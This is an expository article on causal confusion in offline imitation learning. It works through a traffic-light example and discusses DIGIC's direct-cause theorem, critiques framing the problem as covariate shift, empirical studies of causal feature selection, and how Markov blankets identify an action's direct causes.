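# Causal discovery for choosing the inputs of an imitation policy that must survive a change of environment

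## What goes wrong when a policy is copied from recorded demonstrations?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning that builds a controller (for a car, a robot arm or a life-support machine, for example) from recordings of an expert doing the job, rather than from hand-written rules or trial and error. The expert can be a person or a program. The recordings, called demonstrations, pair what the sensors registered with what the expert did next. A training algorithm uses these pairs to build a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions or to probabilities of actions.

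The simplest way to copy a policy from recorded demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the observation, just as a classifier is trained to predict the label of a photograph. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the idea back to 1964.

A policy can match the expert on recorded demonstrations and still fail when the environment changes. This happens when it predicts the expert's actions from features that merely accompany them in the recordings, and the two no longer occur together in the new environment. Chen, Liang and Lin (2024) proposed a remedy called DIGIC, which uses the recordings to identify the features the expert responded to and hides the rest from the policy.

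### Learning from recordings alone

Some obvious remedies, such as letting the policy practise or asking the expert what to do whenever the policy gets into difficulty, are impossible in offline imitation because the learner has only the recordings. In *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) define this setting as one in which the learner has no reward signal, no knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, and no further interaction with that environment.

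They also point out that training in this setting should ideally minimise the disagreement between policy and expert averaged over the situations the *policy* will meet. Nobody has a sample of those situations, so behaviour cloning averages over the situations the *expert* met and assumes the two are similar.

In intensive care, a policy may have to be learned from records because trying out a new strategy on live patients is "ethically and practically unfeasible", as Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) write in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*. They used the records of 78 children on ECMO, a machine that supports patients whose heart or lungs are failing. Their policies take 48 values per hour and predict whether clinicians will raise, lower or leave alone each of four quantities, such as the oxygen concentration. The records don't list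 interventions, so the researchers partly reconstructed the clinicians' actions, inferring an intervention whenever a quantity moved by more than a threshold set by physicians.

The restriction is softer for driving, since a company can test a policy in simulation or on a closed track, but the logs are still fixed. *Lao Siji* (2026), a study of driving in reconstructed street scenes, points out that once the policy reaches a state the human driver never visited, the log describes a different position, time and phase of the traffic. De Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained policy would get into, just to record the response.

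### A traffic light and a neighbouring car

We can define the remaining concepts with a small invented example. A traffic light, L, is red half the time and green the other half. The expert is a human driver, whose action we call A. The driver stops with probability 0.95 when the light is red and 0.05 when it is green. Another car, W, in the next lane stands still with probability 0.9 when the light is red and 0.1 when it is green.

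Three equations generate all the data. L is set by a coin toss, and W and the action A each depend on L and separate noise. These equations form a **structural causal model**, which has one equation per variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the **causal graph**, here L → A and L → W. L is a **direct cause** of the action (also called a parent in the graph) because it enters the expert's decision rule. W is a **spurious feature** because it correlates strongly with the action but does not enter that rule.

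Now suppose that a policy receives only W. Perhaps the camera resolves a large car well and a distant lamp badly. Red and green are equally common, so of all the moments when W stands still, 90% are red. The expert's stopping rate at those moments is therefore

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86,

and the same calculation for the moments when W is moving gives 0.14. Behaviour cloning will reproduce these two numbers faithfully. At a red light in the training town W stands still nine times in ten, so the policy stops with probability

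0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.788,

or 79% of the time. That is poor next to the expert's 95%, but it is clearly better than guessing.

Then the car moves to a town where the neighbouring lane has its own signal. W is still stationary half the time, but independently of L. The policy now stops with probability 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.5, whether the light is red or green.

| Policy's only input | Stops at red, training town | Stops at green, training town | Stops at red, new town | Stops at green, new town |
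|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light L | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| The neighbouring car W | 79% | 21% | 50% | 50% |

The joint probability of the observations changed between the towns, while the policy and the expert's habits stayed the same. Such a difference between training and use is called a **distribution shift**. Further testing in the training town would not have exposed the problem, because fresh recordings from there would have confirmed the 79%.

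The new town also illustrates an **intervention**, which replaces one variable's equation and leaves the others alone. Here a coin toss has replaced W's equation. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. The expert stops in 86% of the moments when W is observed standing still. If somebody forces W to stand still, say by clamping its wheels, the expert stops 50% of the time, which is the overall average, because clamped wheels carry no information about the light. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same difference with a garden sprinkler. Finding the sprinkler on is evidence about the season, but switching it on yourself is not.

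Two variables are **conditionally independent** given a third if, once the third is known, neither carries any further information about the other. When the light L is unknown, the neighbouring car W is very informative about the expert's action (86% against 14%). Once the light is known to be red, the expert stops 95% of the time whether W is moving or not. Kaddour and colleagues state the general rule for causal graphs as the Markov condition, which says that once a variable's parents are known, the variables that aren't downstream of it carry no further information about it.

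Giving the policy both L and W works when the reading of the light is clean and there is plenty of data, because behaviour cloning then learns to ignore W. It stops working once the reading is noisy. Suppose the camera gets the colour wrong one time in five. When the camera reports red and W is moving, the light is red only 31% of the time, so the best prediction on the training data is to stop with probability 0.33. The policy therefore relies on the neighbouring car more than on its own camera, which is statistically justified in the training data but not outside the town.

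### Causal confusion

De Haan and colleagues named this kind of failure. They illustrate it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Model A receives a camera image that includes the dashboard, while model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the demonstrations well, but on the road model B brakes for pedestrians, while model A brakes only when the brake light is already on. Model A has learned to treat the light as the cause of braking, when it is actually an effect.

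Model A had strictly more information than model B and drove worse. The researchers treated this as the telltale symptom and looked for it in standard test problems: a simulated hill-climbing car, a simulated hopping robot and several Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the policy's input (in the games, as a small symbol drawn on the screen) and trained a comparison policy with the same architecture on the same demonstrations without the previous action. Both kinds of policy reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. In use, the policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same score or never reached it. In Pong, the policy with the extra input played worse even though it had lower error on the held-back data.

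In driving results that Wang and colleagues published from a near-photorealistic video game, a policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without them (perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.834 against 0.989), but it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely around those averages, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

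"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" calls this problem "causal misidentification", but "causal confusion" became the common name. The paper proposes a search for the true causes that requires either querying an expert or running trials in the environment, and offline imitation allows neither.

The problem was known before it was called causal confusion, and not everyone accepts that name. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trace the feedback problem to Pomerleau's 1989 work on self-driving and cite a 2006 report of steering policies that depended too heavily on past steering. They also dispute the causal diagnosis, because the recordings in de Haan and colleagues' experiments contained every relevant variable and so left no hidden common cause. Given unlimited data covering every situation, and a policy flexible enough to represent the expert,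 behaviour cloning would recover the expert's rule. They attribute the apparent causal error to a shortage of data or an overly rigid model, and argue that the policy's own feedback then makes it worse.

This seems right in principle, and it agrees with the traffic-light arithmetic, where W drops out once the light is clearly visible and the data plentiful. But in practice nobody has unlimited data that covers every situation, least of all a hospital with 78 patients. Spencer and colleagues also grant that if a common cause went unrecorded, the failure would persist however much data there was.

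Seven years later, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) still call the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They kept a large robot policy frozen and trained a small network to correct its output, using moments when a human operator took over. On a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the frozen policy succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95% with the corrections. When the correcting network also received the frozen policy's intended action as an input, success dropped to 40%, worse than with no corrections. The effect may be milder in more ordinary cases, because here the harmful input is also a term in the quantity the network has to predict. The researchers prove that the network must then learn the whole action from scratch.

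Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, report a more ordinary case, with real two-armed robots on tasks that require memory. Giving the policy a window of past camera images lowered success on two of the four tasks: from 11.1% to zero on searching drawers for a key, and from 40% to 25% on scooping marshmallows. Some of the robots went through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, replaying the demonstrations regardless of what was in front of the camera. The past images helped somewhat on the other two tasks (from zero to 5%, and from 6.5% to 21%). On one of those, swapping mugs, the policy with the full history eventually caught up with the researchers' own method, which passes on only a few key moments, as they added more demonstrations. This supports Spencer and colleagues, and it means that more input commonly makes imitation worse when data is limited,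 but not always.

Ordinary testing on held-back demonstrations can miss such failures. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four types of policy to pick up a ball with a cheap robot arm and compared their errors on held-back demonstrations with their results in 930 real trials. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of its 110 trials, and in 96% of them the arm never left its rest position. Its demonstrations began with a stretch before the human operator moved, and cutting that stretch out raised the success of matched models from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70. Held-back demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the operator eventually moved in every one. The mismatch between error and success arises partly because some policies were scored further into the future than others. Cowling connects the frozen arm to causal confusion only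 by analogy with driving policies that learn from stationary cars to stay stationary.

### Shift from outside, and shift the policy creates

The cases so far mix two reasons why the observations in use differ from those in training. Bo and Ghassami (2026) separate them in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*. *Exogenous* shift comes from outside the policy, such as from a new town, another hospital or a differently calibrated sensor. *Endogenous* shift comes from the policy's own actions, which lead to situations the expert did not get into.

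The brake light is an example of endogenous shift. In the recordings, the light came on because a competent driver had braked. In use, it comes on only if the policy has braked, so a policy that waits for the light before braking may never brake. A car waiting at a red light shows how easily a policy can make this kind of mistake. At ten recordings per second, a thirty-second wait yields 300 examples, and in all but the last the right action is to repeat the previous one. A policy that always repeats its previous action would never pull away, yet it would score above 99% on these examples.

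Endogenous shift can occur without any spurious feature, because mistakes compound. If a policy errs with probability ε at each of T steps and every mistake stays isolated, the expected number of mistakes is Tε. But one mistake may take the policy to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and may keep erring until the end. Each of the T steps then has a probability ε of causing up to T mistakes, so the expected total can grow as fast as T²ε, a bound that Spencer and colleagues take from work by Ross and others in 2011. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the expected total is 0.1 when mistakes stay isolated and up to 10 when they compound. The classic remedy is to let the policy act, ask the expert what it should have done in the states it reached, and add the answers to the training data, but in offline imitation there is no expert to ask.

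Exogenous shift can cause errors without feedback. The policy in the new town would stop at only half the red lights even if what it did at one light had no effect on the next. Bo and Ghassami's main example is a policy that learns in one hospital and then works in another, where staff calibrate devices or chart measurements differently. They tested this on real intensive-care records of vital signs, but with decisions made by a simulated clinician. One cloned policy received the vital signs and a noisy measurement related to the patient's blood lactate. Its error rose sharply when they changed how that measurement was produced, so an extra input can do harm under exogenous shift too.

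Problems like that of the neighbouring car also occur in robotics. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that has to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with a particular background colour. When the robot was tested against a white background, its failures were traced to demonstrations that paired white with the horizontal pull, and rebalancing the demonstrations brought its success rate to 84%. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that if a visual cue accompanied a task during training, a robot policy that takes spoken-style instructions follows the cue even when the instruction asks for something else.

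Most of the well-known evidence for causal confusion, including the brake light, the Atari games and the history experiments, concerns endogenous shift. A policy that must survive a change of environment faces exogenous shift first. The evidence there is thinner, although the bookshelf and hospital examples suggest the same problem. Removing a spurious feature from the policy's inputs can help with both kinds of shift, since a policy that never receives the brake light cannot learn to depend on it. But removing features cannot supply demonstrations for places where the expert never went.

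## Why limit the policy to the direct causes of the expert's actions?

Model B, whose input image left out the dashboard, drove well because the dashboard's brake light had not influenced the human driver's decision to brake. In *DIGIC*, Chen, Liang and Lin (2024) extend this approach to every recorded feature by giving their policy only the direct causes of the expert's action. They prove that this policy does as well as the expert in every environment that differs from the recorded one in certain permitted ways.

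### Matching the expert in every environment

The definition of success starts from an outcome Y, which can be anything that matters and depends on the actions, such as whether the car runs a red light. Let M stand for one environment and 𝕄 for the whole set of environments where the policy may have to work. Write do(π) for the intervention that puts the policy π in charge of the action, and do(π_E) for leaving the expert in charge. The policy generalises if

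P_M(Y | do(π)) = P_M(Y | do(π_E)) for every M in 𝕄.

In each environment, the outcome Y must have the same probabilities whether the policy or the expert is acting. Matching the expert's average is not enough. If Y includes crashes, a policy that arrives on time as often as the expert but crashes more often fails the test.

The definition compares the policy with the expert, not with a fixed standard of performance. The driver in the traffic-light example runs one red light in twenty, and the light is red half the time, so the driver runs a red light in 2.5% of all moments. In a town where the light is red 80% of the time, the figure rises to 4%. A policy with the same two rates generalises perfectly, even though it runs red lights more often in the second town. The policy that watches only the neighbouring car runs a red light in 10.6% of moments in the training town and in 25% once the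 neighbouring lane has its own signal. If the expert performs badly in a new environment, a policy that generalises in this sense will perform just as badly.

### Why the expert's rule carries over

Write M₀ for the environment where the demonstrations were made, and X for the direct causes of the expert's action. Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues concerns the policy

π(A | X) = P_M₀(A | X),

which is what behaviour cloning learns from unlimited data when X is its only input. If the recordings contain all of X, and two assumptions about the new environments hold, this policy generalises to every environment in 𝕄. The reasoning takes four steps.

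1. The expert's action comes from an equation A = f(X, U), where U is the noise in the expert's choices and is independent of X. Once X has a particular value x, only f and U determine how probable each action is. The frequencies in the recordings at X = x are therefore the expert's own rule at x, with nothing of the town mixed in.
2. A permitted change of environment replaces the equations of some other variables and leaves the action's equation alone. The expert would respond to x in the new environment with the same probabilities as before.
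3. Every value of X that occurs in the new environment also occurred in the recordings. The cloned policy has therefore learned the right response to each value it will meet.
4. Now put the policy in the expert's place. The action's equation gives way to an equivalent one and all the other equations stay. Two sets of equations that agree line by line generate the same probabilities for every variable, Y included.

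In a task with many steps, the fourth step of the argument repeats. Equal probabilities for the first action produce equal probabilities for the next observation, and so on to the end of the run.

The policy that watches the neighbouring car fails at the first step. It learned to stop 86% of the time when the neighbour stands still (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86). The 0.95 and 0.05 describe the driver, but the 0.9 and 0.1 depend on how closely the neighbouring car follows the light, which varies between towns. The 86% therefore changes in a different town even if the driver behaves the same way.

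The theorem assumes the direct causes are known. Finding them in the recordings requires another assumption, faithfulness. The four steps do not use faithfulness, but they do require U to be ordinary noise, and they would fail if something unrecorded influenced both the action and the outcome.

### Which changes of environment the theorem allows

Chen and colleagues assume that each new environment differs from the original only by an intervention on observed variables other than the action and the outcome. Under this assumption, neighbouring cars may behave differently, buildings may look different, and even the direct causes may change in frequency. For example, the light may be red 80% of the time.

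Limiting the policy to the direct causes does not help when the expert would decide differently in the new environment. Suppose the recordings come from a town where drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping, and the car moves to a town that forbids it. A human driver would learn the local law and wait, but the policy would turn, because the light is still a direct cause and only the right response to it has changed. The same problem arises when experts have different goals. Clinicians who aim for a lower oxygen level respond differently to the same reading, so a policy that perfectly copies the clinicians in one hospital can be wrong in another.

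Better records can sometimes make the theorem apply to such a case. If the recordings include the local law as a variable, and drivers gave demonstrations under both laws, the law becomes another direct cause. In demonstrations from a single environment with a single law, the law doesn't vary.

Excluding the outcome seems stricter than the argument requires. If the new town were icy, the same braking would lead to more collisions, but the policy and the expert would still collide equally often, which is all the definition requires. The proof does require the equation for the action to stay the same.

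The other assumption, coverage, is that every value of the direct causes that can occur in the new environment was also possible in the original one. A flashing amber light violates it if no demonstration contains one. The policy will still produce an action, but nothing in the recordings ensures that it is right. With several direct causes, the requirement applies to their combinations. If the driver responds to both the light and pedestrians, recordings of pedestrians at red lights and of empty crossings at green lights do not determine what to do about a pedestrian at a green light. Coverage is not required for the weather, the buildings or the neighbouring cars.

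### Why the restriction need not cost accuracy

Limiting the policy to the direct causes does not make its predictions worse, although discarding inputs usually does, provided that the recordings contain all the direct causes. Once these are known, nothing else observed before the action helps predict it, just as the neighbouring car adds no information once the light is known. The 5% of moments when the driver departs from the usual response are noise, which no other earlier observation can predict.

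Limiting the policy to direct causes makes it less accurate in the training environment when it measures a cause poorly. With the camera that gets the colour wrong one time in five, the best guess from the camera alone is right 77% of the time in the training town, compared with 86% from the camera and the neighbouring car together. In the new town, the camera alone is still right 77% of the time, but the rule learned from both drops to 50%.

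Ordinary prediction differs because its inputs often include *effects* of what is being predicted. A doctor infers a disease from its symptoms, which remain informative even if the doctor knows every cause of the disease.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example modelled loosely on skin cancer. The target Y is the sum of two causes and a noise term. Each of two symptoms equals Y plus its own noise, and every noise term has variance 1. Predicting Y from the two causes gives a mean squared error of 1, because the causes carry no information about the noise in Y. Each symptom gives partial information about that noise, so adding both symptoms to the causes lowers the error to 1/3.

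Suppose one symptom reads too high by t in a new population. The best predictor on the original data gave this symptom a weight of 1/3, so its predictions are now off by t/3 on average and its squared error is 1/3 + t²/9. The predictor that uses only the causes still has an error of 1, which is lower only when t exceeds √6, or about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise. A predictor that uses the causes and the stable symptom has an error of 1/2 for any t, so it is always more accurate than the one that uses only the causes.

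In prediction, limiting the inputs to causes protects against a change of environment but greatly reduces accuracy in the original one. In imitation, it need not reduce accuracy, because the expert's action comes after everything the policy observes, so none of the inputs can be effects of that action. This is true even of the brake light, since the light that the policy sees is an effect of earlier braking. Careless recording could still let in a true effect, for instance by pairing each action with a picture taken a moment after it.

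### Is the trouble causal at all?

Spencer and colleagues object that a flexible policy with enough data needs no causal remedy, and screening off also supports this objection. They call the problem covariate shift, meaning that how often each input occurs changes while the right response to it stays the same.

Formally, they argue that an action and its inputs are confounded only if the association in the recordings differs from the one that a controlled experiment would produce. The two agree when the input contains every relevant variable. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) reaches the same conclusion starting from causal inference. It recounts a 2020 theorem by Zhang and others that imitation is always possible when the imitator and the expert share the same observations. It also proposes a causal objective for cloning, based on what the expert would do if placed in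 a state rather than what it did when it happened to be there, and these are the same when everything is recorded.

This exposes a limit of Theorem 1, which shows that the restricted policy succeeds but not that the unrestricted policy fails. The theorem concerns unlimited data, and with unlimited data a policy that uses every input is just as good, as long as the recordings cover every combination of inputs that the new environment can produce.

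The restricted policy can learn from less varied recordings. Suppose the neighbouring car always follows its light in the training town. The recordings then never include a red light with a moving neighbour, however many there are, but this combination makes up a quarter of all moments in the new town. Cloning on both inputs leaves the policy's behaviour in those moments undetermined. Cloning on the light alone needs only examples of red and green, and the recordings contain plenty of both. *CIVIL* (2025) illustrates the problem with a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. If the bowl is always exactly 20 centimetres to the right of the cup, the robot can aim at the cup, at the point 20 centimetres to the left of the bowl, or at any weighted average of the two. Infinitely many policies fit the demonstrations, and they disagree as soon as somebody moves the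 bowl.

Weaker correlations cause a milder version of the same effect. With the original 90% correlation, a red light with a moving neighbour makes up 5% of moments in the training town, so a hundred recordings contain about five examples. There is a 23% chance that the driver ran the light in at least one of those five, which would put the observed stopping rate at 80% or lower. The policy whose only input is the light averages over about fifty red-light examples.

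Spencer and colleagues' own measure of the difference is C, the upper limit of the ratio between how often a situation occurs in use and how often it occurred in the demonstrations. A policy that errs at an average rate ε on the demonstrations errs at a rate of at most Cε in use. Between the two towns, C is 5 for a policy that sees the light and one neighbouring car (25% in use against 5% in the demonstrations). With three neighbouring cars that each follow the light equally loosely, C is 5³ = 125. For a policy that sees only the light, C is 1, because red lights are equally common in both towns. Removing spurious features therefore also reduces covariate shift, and this part of the dispute is mostly about what to call the problem. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) lists "feedback-driven covariate shift" among several names for variations on one problem.

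Chen and colleagues say their coverage assumption is much weaker than the usual ones, which require coverage of all the inputs. They cite as examples Spencer and colleagues and *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021). The comparison with Spencer and colleagues is fair, but Chang and colleagues had already given up full coverage in another way. They need data only on the situations the *expert* visits, though they need all the variables in those situations. They also remark that an expert who visits every possible situation is rare.

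If the neighbouring car always copies the light, we cannot tell from the recordings which one the driver was watching. The missing variation that makes cloning fail therefore also makes causal discovery fail (a failure of faithfulness), and someone would have to supply the answer from outside the data. Restricting the policy to direct causes helps most when the features vary enough to distinguish the causes from features that merely accompany them, but the demonstrations are too few to teach a many-input policy about each combination. Many practical problems are like this. Twenty on/off features alongside the light make about two million combinations, and no hospital or car company has demonstrations of them all. A policy that generalises smoothly between combinations needs far fewer demonstrations, which is why cloning on all the features often works anyway.

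Spencer and colleagues accept that unrecorded common causes do damage, and that errors can compound badly when the policy cannot represent the expert's rule and the expert never visited some situations the policy reaches. Defenders of limiting the policy to direct causes must in turn accept that the limit is unnecessary when data and coverage are ample, and that it does not fix a policy too rigid to represent the expert's rule. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning solved the simulated benchmarks then in common use, so success on such benchmarks is weak evidence for any more sophisticated method.

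Too little data does not explain one recent case. Guo and colleagues found that their correcting network did worse when it received the frozen policy's intended action as an input. They point out that copying this input solved the training problem exactly, so more data would not have removed the shortcut. They add that each known instance of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix or laborious questioning of the expert, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another instance.

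### Do causal features predict better in practice?

The largest test of whether models built on causes work well in new environments comes from outside imitation learning. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examined 16 prediction tasks on tables of data about people, such as whether someone has diabetes, is unemployed or will return to hospital. Each table was divided into natural environments, which for diabetes were groups of survey respondents by race.

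Nastl and Hardt sorted each task's features by consulting published research and, for some hospital data, a medical practitioner. They called a feature "causal" if it almost certainly influences the target and the target has no plausible influence on it. "Arguably causal" features include these and the doubtful ones. In the diabetes task, 4 of the 25 features were causal (education and former smoking, for example) and 17 were arguably causal (including obesity, which may be a cause or a consequence). The causal set had between 4 and 20 features across the tasks, with 5 out of 7,491 for two intensive-care tasks. They trained a wide range of models on each set, about 42,000 in total, and tested them in the original environment and in new ones.

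In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the best accuracy in both kinds of environment, within the margin of error. The arguably causal set also beat the causal set in all 16. In 7 tasks, the causal features carried so little information that the models almost always predicted the most common answer. The drop in accuracy from the original environment to the new one was significantly smaller with all the features in 7 tasks. It was smaller with the causal set only for hospital mortality, where the causal model again predicted the most common answer. Adding known *effects* of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all 5 tasks that had any.

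Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few wrong labels could explain this by removing and adding single features and by trying 500 random subsets of features per task. They found one exception, a task of predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, where models transferred better without the feature that records which skill the question tests. That feature is almost certainly a cause, so the exception does not support using only causes. Selecting the causes automatically did not help either. The PC algorithm, a standard tool for causal discovery, identified causes in only 4 of 14 tasks, and for unemployment it selected the number of weeks worked in the past year, which is more plausibly an effect.

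Nastl and Hardt do not think the results refute the theory, which says that a predictor built on *all* the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the features may be arbitrarily large. Real environments may differ only mildly, the datasets may lack many causes, and the mechanism may vary. They mention that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but much less so in California. They think the burden of proof now lies with those who recommend causal methods.

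Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied by examining the three tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth as predictors of income, had an unstable relation to the target across environments, while many of the other features had a stable one. A model with all the features could rely on the stable ones, so it is unsurprising that it performed better. They infer that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded variables interfered.

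Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which the influence of the "non-causal" features changes sign in the new environment, and the causal predictor performed best on it. This shows only that such cases can exist. The "non-causal" features also appear directly in their equation for the target, so the example demonstrates the danger of unstable features, whether or not they are causal.

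Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute this to unrecorded variables that influence both features and target and that differ between environments. State policy, for instance, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. An extra feature can then improve predictions by carrying information about the missing variable, even if the feature doesn't cause the target. They tested Nastl and Hardt's feature sets on tasks of this kind and obtained the following average accuracies in new environments.

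| Training method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The last three methods are designed to withstand a change of environment. The causal set does clearly worst under all five methods, but the arguably causal set does slightly better than the full set of features under three of them. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from leaving out probable causes rather than other features. This suggests that pruning a policy's inputs too eagerly is risky, which is roughly what one would expect from Theorem 1, since it requires the complete set of causes.

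Later results are more favourable. *CAFE* (2026) uses an estimated causal structure as a loose guide for constructing new features. Under artificial shifts, its accuracy fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods, though the shifts were designed to leave the causal mechanism intact. On census data, it kept 91% to 95% of its performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) also reports better accuracy in new environments, by choosing features whose predictive value varies little across several environments. Neither method limits a model to the direct causes, so neither overturns Nastl and Hardt's finding.

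Nastl and Hardt's results may carry over only partly to imitation. Effects of the target helped prediction in their study, and a policy has none among its inputs. But only 5 of their 16 tasks had features that they classed as effects, so this cannot fully explain their results. Whether the data include all the causes probably matters more. Nobody can list everything that makes a person unemployed, but a program that drives a simulated car acts on a known list of numbers, and the recordings can contain all of them. The program's decision rule also stays the same in a new environment, while the process that determines incomes differs from state to state. The theorem's conditions are therefore realistic for such experts, although they were not for the tables.

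Data from human experts are more like the tabular data, because a clinician notices things that no monitor records, and habits differ between hospitals. But the shift can be stronger in imitation, which favors limiting the policy to direct causes. A policy in control of a car can break a correlation completely, as happens with the brake light, whereas the census changes only gradually from one state to the next. Neither Nastl and Hardt nor their critics tested a policy that acts, and the study seems to be a better measure of the harm from an incomplete list of causes than of the benefit of a complete one.

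### Small errors still accumulate

Theorem 1 describes a policy that copies the expert's rule exactly. A real policy makes some errors, and hiding the spurious features does not stop those errors from building up over a run.

When a driver keeps a car in its lane, the direct cause of steering is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, which a competent driver never lets exceed 30 centimetres. A policy given only this distance has exactly the right input. But if a run of small mistakes takes the car 80 centimetres off centre, the policy has no training example for that distance. The coverage assumption does not rule this out, because it concerns only the values that would arise under the expert's rule, and an imperfect copy of that rule can produce others.

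How much the restriction can help depends on the ratio C. Spencer and colleagues prove that when C is finite, the expected number of mistakes over T steps is also at most TCε. With the earlier figures (ε = 0.001 and T = 100), a C of 5 lowers the limit from 10 mistakes to 0.5. If the policy can reach situations that the expert never visited, C is infinite and the limit stays at 10. Hiding a feature such as the brake light can lower C because the policy's behaviour no longer feeds back through that feature, but not when the direct causes themselves drift out of range.

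Remedies for compounding errors need something besides the expert's recordings. One option, which *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* attributes to Laskey and others, is to disturb the expert's controls while recording, so that the demonstrations include recoveries. Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to find out which situations the policy will reach. Chang and colleagues add a large batch of recordings from a less skilled controller, learn from them how the environment responds, and penalise the policy for entering regions that the batch does not cover. On a simulated humanoid robot, their method imitated the expert using only 100 expert examples and a million from a controller that scored less than half as well, while cloning failed. They note that any method that relies on expert data alone remains exposed to compounding errors in the worst case. This applies equally to a policy that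 sees only the direct causes.

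## How can recordings alone show which features are direct causes?

Theorem 1 assumes the direct causes are known, but in practice we have to infer them from the recordings. Very different causal graphs can produce identical data, so the recordings alone may not be enough to identify the direct causes.

### What recordings cannot settle

In the traffic-light example, the light influences both the neighbouring car and the expert's action (W ← L → A). In a second town, a sensor in the road detects the neighbouring car and switches the light, which the expert then obeys (W → L → A). In a third, less plausible town, the expert's action switches the light and the neighbouring car follows it (A → L → W). With suitable probabilities, all three towns produce the same recordings, in which W and A are correlated but the correlation disappears once L is known. Collecting more recordings would therefore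 not show which town they came from.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a **Markov equivalence class**. Observational data can identify the class but not the true graph within it, as *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) explains. Graphs in the same class link the same pairs of variables and have the same *v-structures*, where two unlinked variables share an effect, as Peters (2014) summarises in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*.

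V-structures, in which two unrelated variables cause a third, are recognisable because knowing the common effect creates a dependence between its causes, whereas knowing a common cause removes the dependence between its effects. Suppose a car halts exactly when the driver brakes and the road is dry, and that braking is unrelated to the road's condition. If we know that the car failed to halt, learning that the road was dry tells us that the driver didn't brake.

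### Why the action is an easier case

The light was recorded before the driver acted, so the action cannot have switched it, which rules out the third town. The first two towns differ in whether the neighbouring car influences the light. But in both, the light is the only direct cause of the action, so a policy needs no other input.

The same reasoning works for larger graphs. The **Markov blanket** of a variable is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes it independent of all the others. It consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For a disease, these would be the causes of the disease, its symptoms, and any other causes of those symptoms. Those other causes matter because a cough, for instance, is weaker evidence of pneumonia if the patient smokes. If the features include none of an action's effects, the action's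 Markov blanket contains only its direct causes.

Chen and colleagues express this with the **moral graph**, which is built by linking every two variables that share a child and then dropping all the arrowheads. A variable's neighbours in the moral graph are its Markov blanket, so the neighbours of the action are its direct causes. Equivalent graphs have the same links and the same v-structures, and therefore the same moral graph. It can thus be determined from the recordings, even though the directions of some arrows cannot.

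Another proof does not use the moral graph. In *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, Chen and Bhatia (2024; a different Chen) study predictors whose workings are hidden, such as a neural network trained by someone else, and ask which input features influence the output. The same question arises with an expert. They call a feature X a direct cause if forcing X to a different value, with all the other features held fixed, can change the probabilities of the output. They prove that X is a direct cause exactly when the output still depends on X once all the other features are known. The result requires that the output cannot influence the features, that no unrecorded variable influences both the output and a feature, and that every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring. In terms of an expert's action, the proof goes as follows.

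1. Under the first two conditions, the features and the action can be associated only through the influence of the features on the action. Forcing the features to certain values would therefore give the same action probabilities as observing those values.
2. Suppose X carries no information about the action once the other features are known. Then the recorded action probabilities stay the same when X varies and the others don't. By step 1, forcing X to vary would not change them either, so X is not a direct cause.
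3. Suppose X does carry information. Then there are two values of X, with the other features equal, at which the expert acts differently. By step 1, forcing X from one value to the other would change the action, so X is a direct cause.

The definition of a direct cause describes an experiment, and the proof shows how to get the result without running the experiment. The proof depends mostly on step 1, which would no longer be justified if something unrecorded influenced both the action and a feature.

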